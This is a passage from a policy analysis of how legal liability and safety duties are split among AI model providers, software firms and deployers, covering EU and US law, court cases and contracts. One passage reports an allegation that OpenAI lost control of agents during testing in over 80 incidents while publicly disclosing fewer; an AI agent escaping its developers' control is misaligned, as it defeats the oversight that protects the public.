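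In the paper's own version of the 0.49 example, the companies can renegotiate the revenue split once they know the floor. The provider then takes about 88% of the revenue, invests 0.245 and earns about 0.37, while the specialist earns nothing. Final safety is again 0.49. The researchers also solved 49,686 versions of a larger game, in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. They again found that a floor could backfire when it was slightly too low and fell mainly on the specialist. In an example with three specialists, each in a different field, a floor of 1.2 for all the specialists reduced safety in two fields. Adding a floor of 0.8 for the provider prevented this.

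The game's main weakness is that it treats safety as one number, so the specialist can make up for anything the provider leaves undone. A software firm can teach a model to read payslips better, but it can't easily remove the model's ability to attack a bank's computers. In the game, the specialist also can't make the product less safe, but real fine-tuning sometimes weakens a provider's safeguards. The game assumes perfect enforcement, although a supervisor may struggle to tell whether an assistant meets the floor. It also assumes that customers pay for every improvement in safety, but many lenders couldn't detect one.

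In the basic game, the provider earns all its revenue from the regulated product. A real provider sells the same model to hospitals, employers and software companies in many countries. If one country set a minimum safety standard for loan assistants, the provider would gain little by making the whole model less safe. It might still drop work that helps only lenders, such as testing the model on payslips from people with two jobs. The standard therefore seems more likely to backfire for safety work specific to one field than for general safeguards.

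To test this theory, researchers would need a rule that applied to deployers or software firms but not to their suppliers. They would compare how much suppliers tested for the regulated use before and after the rule, with a similar unregulated use as a control. They would need to measure effort as well as results, because models improve so quickly that a supplier could cut its testing and still release a safer product. They would also need to know how safe products were before the rule, because the theory predicts harm only from minimum safety standards set slightly below that level. New York City's audit rules for hiring software might offer a partial test, although they don't set a minimum level of safety.

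The game also leaves out courts. Suppose the provider expects to pay 0.25 in compensation if it invests nothing, falling steadily to zero as its investment rises to 0.5. With an equal split and no floors, the provider would invest 0.5, and final safety would be 0.75. A floor between 0.625 and 0.75 on the specialist alone would still lower final safety, but the provider would still invest 0.25, and final safety would stay above the 0.5 reached with neither rules nor liability. Provider liability would therefore limit the damage from a badly chosen floor but not prevent it.

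### Making the party that can prevent harm pay for it

Many economists would place liability on the least-cost avoider (Calabresi's "cheapest cost avoider"), the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Having to pay for the harm gives that party a reason to prevent it.

In the earlier example, the provider could correct a shared fault for £2 million, while each of the 400 lenders could guard against it for £20,000. Suppose the uncorrected fault would cost each lender's customers £15,000, or £6 million in total. If the lenders are liable, each will pay £15,000 in compensation rather than £20,000 for precautions, and nobody will prevent the harm. If the provider were liable for the full £6 million, it would correct the fault, because doing so would cost a third as much.

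The lenders could in theory agree to pay the provider £5,000 each to do it. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the cheapest solution no matter who was legally liable. But each of the 400 lenders would do best if the others paid, and many have no contract with the provider.

The idea is harder to apply when both sides should take care. If only the provider pays for misread payslips, lenders have less reason to let applicants ask for a second look. The usual answer is to reduce the provider's share of the liability when a lender has been careless, but a court then has to decide how much each party could have done, and the evidence is scattered among several companies.

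Liability also works poorly when the responsible party can't pay. Imagine a software firm with £1 million in assets whose AI assistant has a one in ten chance of causing £20 million of harm. A £500,000 precaution would remove the risk, and it is worth taking because the expected harm is £2 million. But the firm can lose only its £1 million, so its own expected loss is £100,000, and it does better financially by skipping the precaution and risking bankruptcy.

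The law can let injured people collect the rest from the provider. The provider would then have an expected loss of up to £1.9 million and a strong reason to insist on the precaution, or even pay for it. But it would need a way to check that the firm had complied, and it might stop selling to small firms.

A provider may also be unable to pay. The damage from an attack on many banks' computers could exceed the assets of even a very large company, and a smaller developer of open models might have almost nothing. If the law lets victims recover everything from the lenders, lenders will pay for a danger they could not have prevented. Compulsory insurance could help in moderate cases, because insurers have reason to ask about precautions and charge more to firms that neglect them. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability for those who deploy agents could discourage their use if deployers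 have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. This difficulty supports the paper's case for its own legal and technical system, which is a reason for some caution about the warning, but insurers do need some record of past losses to set a price. Liability is a weak incentive to prevent harms that no company could pay for, which strengthens the case for oversight in advance.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

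The EU places most strict liability (liability without proof of fault) on manufacturers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will apply to software and other products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, one of the directive's recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal articles, expressly treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

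Suppose a hospital's AI assistant leaves a drug allergy out of a discharge letter, and the patient becomes seriously ill as a result. A software firm sold the assistant under its own name and built it on another company's foundation model.

| Party | When it is liable under the directive | A defence open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | The assistant is defective, even if the fault lies in the model | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time |
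| Model provider | The software firm built in or authorised the model, and a defect in the model made the assistant defective | The defect came from the assistant's design or the software firm's instructions |
| Firm that substantially modified the assistant without its maker's consent | It supplied the modified version or put it into service | The defect lies in a part it did not change |
| Importer, if the maker is outside the EU | Alongside the maker | It did not place the product on the market |
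| Hospital | Usually not, unless it developed the assistant for its own use | National negligence law may still apply |

A component can be intangible, and the definition includes digital services that a product needs in order to work. That seems to cover a model the assistant reaches over the internet. The two companies are likely to argue over the provider's defence, because the software firm will blame the model for the omission and the provider will blame the firm's instructions. If both are liable, the patient can claim the whole amount from either of them without waiting for the outcome. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law.

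The directive also gives manufacturers a reason to take care after the sale. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect arose after the sale, but not if the cause was its own software update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The court must also presume that the assistant was defective, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, if the manufacturer withholds evidence the court ordered it to disclose or if the patient shows that the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Setting minimum safety rules for providers could therefore also make them easier to sue.

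The directive does much less for a rejected loan applicant. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. A loan refusal is none of these, so an applicant with two jobs would have to rely on other law, such as rules on discrimination, data protection or consumer credit. The directive may therefore make providers more careful about medical errors without giving them much reason to correct misread payslips.

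It also does not solve the problem of companies that can't pay. Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers, preferably without public money, but they don't have to.

Some governments will miss the 9 December 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law. Austria's consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November, and five days before the deadline the government had not put a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. If a country is late, its courts will generally have to keep applying the old law in disputes between private parties, but they must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

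The European Commission also proposed separate rules to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules.

### Mobley v. Workday and the liability of vendors

American courts are considering a related question in a case about hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

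Workday replied that anti-discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) found that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency, but let the case continue because the law's definition of an employer includes its agents, and Workday might be one. If employers had delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday's software, Workday could be liable for how the software did it.

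During the hearing, the judge asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly programmed its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer who didn't know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination, which meant nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be. The court concluded that agent liability exists to close this gap.

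It is unclear how far up the supply chain this reasoning applies. The court relied on the allegation that Workday's tools took part in decisions rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically. A foundation model provider that only supplied a model to a company like Workday could argue that no employer had delegated anything to it. A software firm whose loan assistant automatically rejects applicants looks more like Workday, although different laws govern lending.

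The case grew in May 2025, when the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal test for this step as a "low bar". In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

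More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that applicants reported the same results at 112 employers that used a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that didn't. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

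Law360 reports that a judge in the case allowed Workday to withhold its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protects it. If other courts agree, vendors will have a reason to run their tests through lawyers, and lawsuits will reveal less about how well products work. A supervisor with its own power to demand test results might avoid this problem, if the law made clear how privilege applied to its demands.

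### A ruling against a deployer

In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a Canadian tribunal held a deployer responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

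*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply and considered the matter closed.

The decision is final for the two parties but does not bind other courts. The airline could have found this fairly simple error by comparing the chatbot's answers with its own policy, so it was probably the least-cost avoider. The chatbot's supplier was not part of the case. An award of this size would do little by itself to change a large company's behaviour. Most customers would not go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, and a company may find it cheaper to pay the few who do than to test its chatbot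 properly.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI, which followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, concerns a developer's own conduct. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

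California's suit against OpenAI relies on two broad areas of state law. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance rules cover interference with rights that a whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

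The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each affected customer separately. Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged practices, and asks for court orders to make it change them. Such orders would probably affect OpenAI's effort more than the penalties would. They would also resemble oversight, except that a judge would be setting safety requirements for one company after an incident, without a specialist regulator's staff.

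The case is less than three weeks old, and the court has not ruled on any of the allegations. OpenAI also faces a suit that Florida filed in June over ChatGPT's safety. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the suit's claims, so that case may do more to clarify when a provider must compensate people for harm from a product it sells.

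### How contracts move the cost back to deployers

A provider that a court holds liable may not bear the final cost. Who bears it depends largely on contracts between companies, which commonly use three kinds of terms.

A liability cap limits what a supplier must pay a customer, often to the previous year's fees. In the earlier example, the provider could spend £2 million to correct a fault that would otherwise cause £6 million of harm. Suppose the lenders compensate their customers and then claim the money back up the supply chain, but the provider's contracts cap its liability at a year's fees, which are £3,000 for each lender's use of the model. The provider can then lose at most £1.2 million, which is less than the cost of correcting the fault. Each lender is left with £12,000 of the loss, which is less than the £20,000 it would cost to guard against the fault. The cap therefore leaves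 neither the provider nor the lenders with enough financial incentive to prevent the harm.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses if someone sues it. Providers often indemnify business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, if the customer meets certain conditions. In return, customers may indemnify the provider against claims that arise from their own products or from misuse of the model. If a rejected applicant sued the provider over a loan assistant, the provider could use such an indemnity to recover its losses from the software firm. The software firm might have a similar indemnity from the lender.

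A provider's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its model, might require a lender to have a person review every loan refusal. That is sensible advice, but it also helps the provider in a dispute, because a lender that skipped the reviews has broken the contract and may lose its indemnity. In the safety game, this means the provider has set a floor for the downstream firm without accepting one for itself. If the provider relies on loan officers to catch misread payslips, it has less reason to improve how the model reads them.

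Deployers can also pass costs on to their clients. JPMorgan leaves clients to bear losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The Product Liability Directive would not change that, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

Customers with enough bargaining power can push responsibility back onto their suppliers. After the 2025 ruling in the Workday case, Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* advised employers to ask vendors how they test for bias and to require contractual assurances about discrimination. A large bank might get such assurances from a software firm, and perhaps from a provider. A small lender will more often have to accept the standard terms or buy nothing.

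Under the Product Liability Directive, a company's liability to an injured person can't be "limited or excluded by a contractual provision". The patient in the hospital example could therefore recover the full amount from the provider, even if the provider's contract with the software firm capped its liability at a very low amount. The two companies could still dispute who finally pays. The directive expressly allows a software firm to waive its claim against the maker of a defective software component only if that maker is a small business, which the leading model providers are not. For larger companies, much will depend on national law.

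A legislator who wants liability to make providers more careful therefore has to consider these contracts as well as the right to sue. The law could stop large providers from using caps or indemnities to pass on losses from faults that only the provider could have corrected. Lenders would still pay for losses caused by their own careless settings and missing reviews. Providers would probably raise their prices to cover the added risk, and some might refuse customers whose use of the model they could not check.

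## Dividing legal duties between provider and deployer

Companies can use contracts to shift costs to each other only where the law allows it, and some laws now assign part of the responsibility directly. The EU AI Act does this in the most detail, with separate duties for the company that trains a foundation model, the company that sells a finished AI system and the organisation that uses it. American states have mostly regulated either model providers or deployers.

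### Four sets of duties in the EU

The EU AI Act began as a law about AI systems and their uses. Its first draft did not cover foundation models, and legislators added them after generative AI spread, according to the legal note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The marked-up text from Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that the Act covers model providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based.

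| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of any foundation model | Document training and testing, tell system providers what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | All of the above, and also test the model against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
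| System provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data, build in logging and human oversight, achieve suitable accuracy, write instructions, assess the system before sale and monitor it afterwards |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs, tell people when it helps to decide about them |

Systemic risk means large-scale harm that comes from the most capable models and can spread through the supply chain. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses this risk. Providers of smaller open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

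A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the systemic-risk duties. Gardhouse and colleagues list four dangers that every provider following the code must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The provider must test the model with the tools an agent would use, allow a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, and hold back the model if its risk is unacceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code creates a legal presumption of compliance. But the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states that such codes create no presumption, although providers can rely on them to demonstrate compliance.

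The EU AI Act covers AI used in lending through its rules for high-risk systems. These rules apply to AI used for listed purposes, including recruitment, education and judging whether a person is creditworthy, and to AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. A lender that uses a credit-scoring system must assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. An applicant who is refused can ask the lender to explain what part the system played in the decision.

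### How a customer becomes a provider

A software firm or lender takes on a system provider's duties if it does any of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, in a way the original assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

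The first case includes, for example, a lender that buys a loan assistant and sells it to other lenders as "our assistant", although a contract can leave some of the work with the original maker. The last includes a lender that starts using a general office assistant to score applicants.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The 2026 amendment specifies that this help involves sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. It also allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for refusing. However, the original provider owes no help if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

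A different test applies to a firm that modifies the model itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission proposed treating the firm as a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold would be 10<sup>25</sup>. A firm that doesn't know the original figure can use a third of the Commission's general thresholds, which are 10<sup>25</sup> for models with systemic risk and 10<sup>23</sup> for others. A firm that becomes a provider this way has documentation duties only for its modification.

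Very few software firms will reach the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, so a firm would usually have to do more than thirty times the typical amount. The threshold is easy to apply and spares small firms a great deal of paperwork, but it doesn't account for how dangerous a modification is. A firm that deliberately removed a model's safeguards would normally stay far below it.

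### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready. It left the duties for foundation models in place.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original list of banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of foundation model providers, for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine model providers; most transparency rules; the AI Office's new powers over systems |
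| 2 December 2026 | The "nudification" ban; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties of foundation model providers, for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems on the list of uses, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

Until December 2027, most of the Act's duties in force apply to the companies that train models. The 400 lenders must still follow data protection, consumer credit and discrimination law, but their loan assistants don't yet have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy or human oversight.

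Some assistants may not have to meet them after that date either. A system already on the market by 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, and the preamble to the European Union's law extends this exemption to further copies of the same type. A software firm that sold its first copy in November 2027 could keep selling the unchanged product for years without meeting those rules. The law does not specify whether replacing the foundation model inside the assistant counts as a significant change. If it does, firms will have a reason to keep an old model even when a newer one reads payslips better. Otherwise, a system could stay exempt after its main component has been replaced. Public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for the high-risk systems they use, but lenders have none.

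### Who supervises whom

The European Commission alone supervises foundation models, through its AI Office. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask the provider for access to the model through an API or other means, including source code.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the amendment enlarged the AI Office's share. From 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, the AI Office has had exclusive competence over systems whose model and application come from the same provider or from companies in the same group. It also supervises AI systems that belong to the largest online platforms and search engines. The exceptions are:

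- systems related to products under EU safety legislation
- systems for critical infrastructure
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide
- systems for the administration of justice.

The AI Office alone supervises the provider and any deployer in the same corporate group. National authorities still supervise other deployers, so a hospital that buys an assistant from the company that made the model has a different supervisor from that company.

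The AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and order a company to explain its system and keep documents. It can compel cooperation by imposing payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also make a company's promises legally binding. Using these powers requires skilled staff, and the amendment provides for "adequate" resources without giving a figure. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments currently have the technical expertise to supervise agents.

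### A provider's own chatbot

A company that trains a model and offers a chatbot built on it to the public is both the model provider and the system provider, and the AI Office supervises it in both roles. The company has to meet the duties for its model, tell people they are dealing with an AI system, and mark the content the chatbot generates. A person who uses the chatbot privately has no duties as a deployer.

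Whether the chatbot is also a high-risk system depends on its purpose, and a general chatbot has no single purpose. The Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's other materials indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. For example, a provider that forbade credit scoring in its terms would not avoid the high-risk classification if its advertisements showed a bank using the system to rank applicants.

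Suppose a lender's staff start pasting applications into the chatbot and asking which to approve. Who is responsible for the system depends on whether the chatbot's maker consistently excluded such uses in its documentation. If it did, the lender has changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with no right to the maker's help. If it didn't, the chatbot may have been high-risk from the start, in which case its maker should have met the full set of duties.

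### A lender's assistant built on the same model

In the example of the 400 lenders, a software firm builds the loan assistant on that company's model and sells it under its own name. From December 2027, the division would look like this:

| Party | Role under the Act | What it owes in the payslip case | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Provider of a foundation model | Information about the model's abilities and limits | AI Office |
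| Software firm | System provider | Tests of the assistant's accuracy, instructions, monitoring after sale | A national authority, possibly the financial supervisor |
| Lender | Deployer | Trained loan officers, monitoring, logs, explanations to applicants | The national financial supervisor |

This arrangement roughly follows the sorting test described earlier, because each party answers mainly for what it can change. The duties apply only if the assistant is high-risk, which it is when it recommends approving or refusing a loan. The Act exempts systems on its high-risk list that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and do not profile people. A cheaper product that copied figures from payslips into a form might qualify for this exemption. It could misread the payslips of people with two jobs just as badly, and even a careful loan officer would be deciding from the wrong numbers.

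If the model provider itself sold the loan assistant, the AI Office would supervise it as the system provider, while the financial supervisor would still supervise the lender. The exception for finance covers AI systems "provided by" financial institutions, such as an assistant that a bank develops on its own model. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the exception as covering systems "used by" financial institutions, which would put the provider's loan assistant under the financial supervisor too. The regulation's wording is the better guide, but a national authority that reads it differently could easily open a case that belongs to the AI Office.

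### American state laws

The United States has no general federal law that divides duties this way. Three states have passed laws aimed at the largest developers, and Colorado has one that also binds deployers.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
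| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, and annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools that influence important decisions about consumers | Disclosures and records, with a chance for consumers to correct data and sometimes to get human review | 1 January 2027 |

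*New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, reports that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York put the office that oversees the law inside its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these developers.

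The three laws concern catastrophes. California's defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A model that caused 400 lenders to refuse the wrong applicants would fall well outside that definition. A developer might have to disclose how it guards against cyberattacks but nothing that would help a lender.

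Colorado's 2024 law required both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as lending. It never took effect, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. The new law applies to technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Developers and deployers still have disclosure and record-keeping duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

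The new law also limits companies' use of contracts to shift costs. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* reports that liability depends on the system's intended use, and that a contract cannot indemnify a party for its own violations. If a software firm failed to make a required disclosure, it couldn't use its standard terms to pass the penalty to the lender. Colorado's rule governs the arrangement between the companies, unlike the EU's product liability rules, which protect the injured person from such terms.

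The law protects applicants less than this may suggest. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that many industries likely to use such tools are exempt, that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that individuals cannot sue under it. EPIC is a privacy advocacy group that wants stronger rules, but these limits are plain in the statute. The attorney general must also write detailed regulations before the law takes effect. The developer xAI has challenged the law in federal court, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the case could delay the start. In July, National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) still gave the date as 1 January 2027 and advised companies to prepare for it.

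Colorado's retreat is some evidence that broad duties on deployers are hard to sustain politically. The original law required thousands of organisations to assess systems they had mostly bought from others, and legislators postponed and then replaced it. The laws on large developers have fewer, though wealthy, opponents because they affect only a handful of companies.

### The proposed federal regulator and the White House accord

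Federal policy in 2026 has also focused on model developers. In June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, and OpenAI changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered these demands excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), and developers wanted something more predictable.

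On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. Within days it emerged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House was reviewing. Claims Journal reports that Bessent's version would have let Wall Street firms and AI companies set safety standards jointly. This would have given some of the largest deployers a say in their suppliers' rules that neither the EU AI Act nor the state laws give them.

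The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* supports the general idea but identifies several weaknesses. If the industry paid for its own evaluation, the body might have the same conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid them. The article therefore proposes funding the writing of safety standards entirely from outside the industry, while letting AI companies fund shared testing tools. It also warns that a body without guaranteed access could evaluate only what companies chose to show it, and that a one-off certificate means little for a system that keeps changing.

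By late August the administration had circulated a draft executive order to create a new AI regulator, but the effort had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the companies agreed to four layers of checks, including external evaluators and independent board-level oversight. The accord carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out. It mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported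 that the White House was considering whether to make it binding, but no binding version has followed so far.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside evaluators more access, which is consistent with the accord, though the accord may not be the reason. But a supervisor could not have compelled them to do so, and the accord gives deployers no right to see the evaluators' findings. The accord also hasn't stopped states from acting, since California sued OpenAI less than two months after the signing.

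### Duties that fall between the model and the system

A division like the EU's works only if people can tell where the model ends and the system begins. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents for definitions. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model, many of which described a model only as part of a system. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model without first defining an AI model.

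For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose defining the model as the trained parameters and the architecture that arranges them, and the system as the model plus everything else, including the interface for inputs and outputs. In the lending example, a software firm that fine-tunes the model on old loan files changes the model, while one that only writes instructions and connects a credit database is building a system.

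However, providers rarely sell a model on its own. Most customers reach it through an online service that also includes filters and standing instructions. Suppose the provider tightens a privacy filter so that it removes employers' names from uploaded documents. Without those names, the assistant starts to treat a payslip from a second job as a duplicate. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, the model has not changed, so its documentation is still accurate. The software firm hasn't changed anything either. Each company could truthfully report that its own part works as described, even though 400 lenders are wrongly refusing applicants.

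The boundary between provider and deployer can affect who is held responsible and whether a remedy fixes the problem. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added elicited the material. In Italy, the data protection authority stopped ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model, and allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. Sun and colleagues observe that the personal data may have remained inside the model, where the disclosures could not affect it. The Chinese court could trace the harm to particular components. Responsibility would be much harder to assign for a payslip error that appears only when a certain model is combined with a certain filter, even if the law defined the boundary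 more clearly.

Agents widen these gaps. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, most agents qualify as AI systems under the Act, but many will not count as high-risk, because that depends on their intended purpose, which is hard to fix in advance for a tool with so many uses. The accuracy rules also assume that someone can say what a correct answer is. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. A provider's accuracy figure for such an agent would reveal little about how well it did the job.

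### Two authorities and one loan assistant

The EU's division by corporate group produces some odd results. If the model provider bought one of the software firms, supervision of that firm's loan assistant would pass from a national authority to the AI Office, even though neither the software nor the lenders had changed. An assistant that sent easy applications to its maker's own model and difficult ones to a competitor's would fit neither category neatly. Gardhouse and colleagues expect agents to cause more disputes over jurisdiction, which would delay action while authorities resolve them.

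Supervisors' responsibilities can also overlap in finance. The Act makes the financial supervisor responsible for high-risk systems that financial institutions sell or use in direct connection with their services. Because the lender uses the software firm's system, a broad reading would put both companies under the financial supervisor, while a narrow one would leave the software firm to the country's general market surveillance authority. An applicant who alleged ethnic discrimination could also involve an equality body. Under the amendment, that body must request the Act's documentation from the market surveillance authority instead of the company, but it keeps any powers it has under other laws.

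How fast authorities can cooperate depends on who built the assistant. If an independent software firm built it, a national authority that cannot get the information it needs about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. If the model provider built the assistant itself, the national authority has to send a reasoned request, and the AI Office can take up to four months just to decide whether to act. Meanwhile, the financial supervisor could order the lenders to check payslips by hand, which would protect applicants but not fix the fault.

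Sharing information has limits too. Serious incident reports about high-risk systems under the AI Office's control go to the AI Office, which forwards them to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If that is Ireland and the lenders are in Poland, the Polish supervisor gets the report only if someone forwards it again. The European Union also restricts the use of information that the AI Office collects with its new powers to the purposes of the AI Act, so a financial supervisor might not be able to use it in a case under consumer credit law.

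### A duty without the information to meet it

The lender needs information from others to meet its duties in the EU. To assess the effect on applicants' rights, it needs to know which applicants the assistant tends to misjudge. To explain a refusal, it needs to know how the assistant interpreted the payslips. But the model provider owes its information to system providers, such as the software firm, and not to the lender. The software firm then has to pass on what matters in its instructions, and it can't include a weakness that nobody told it about.

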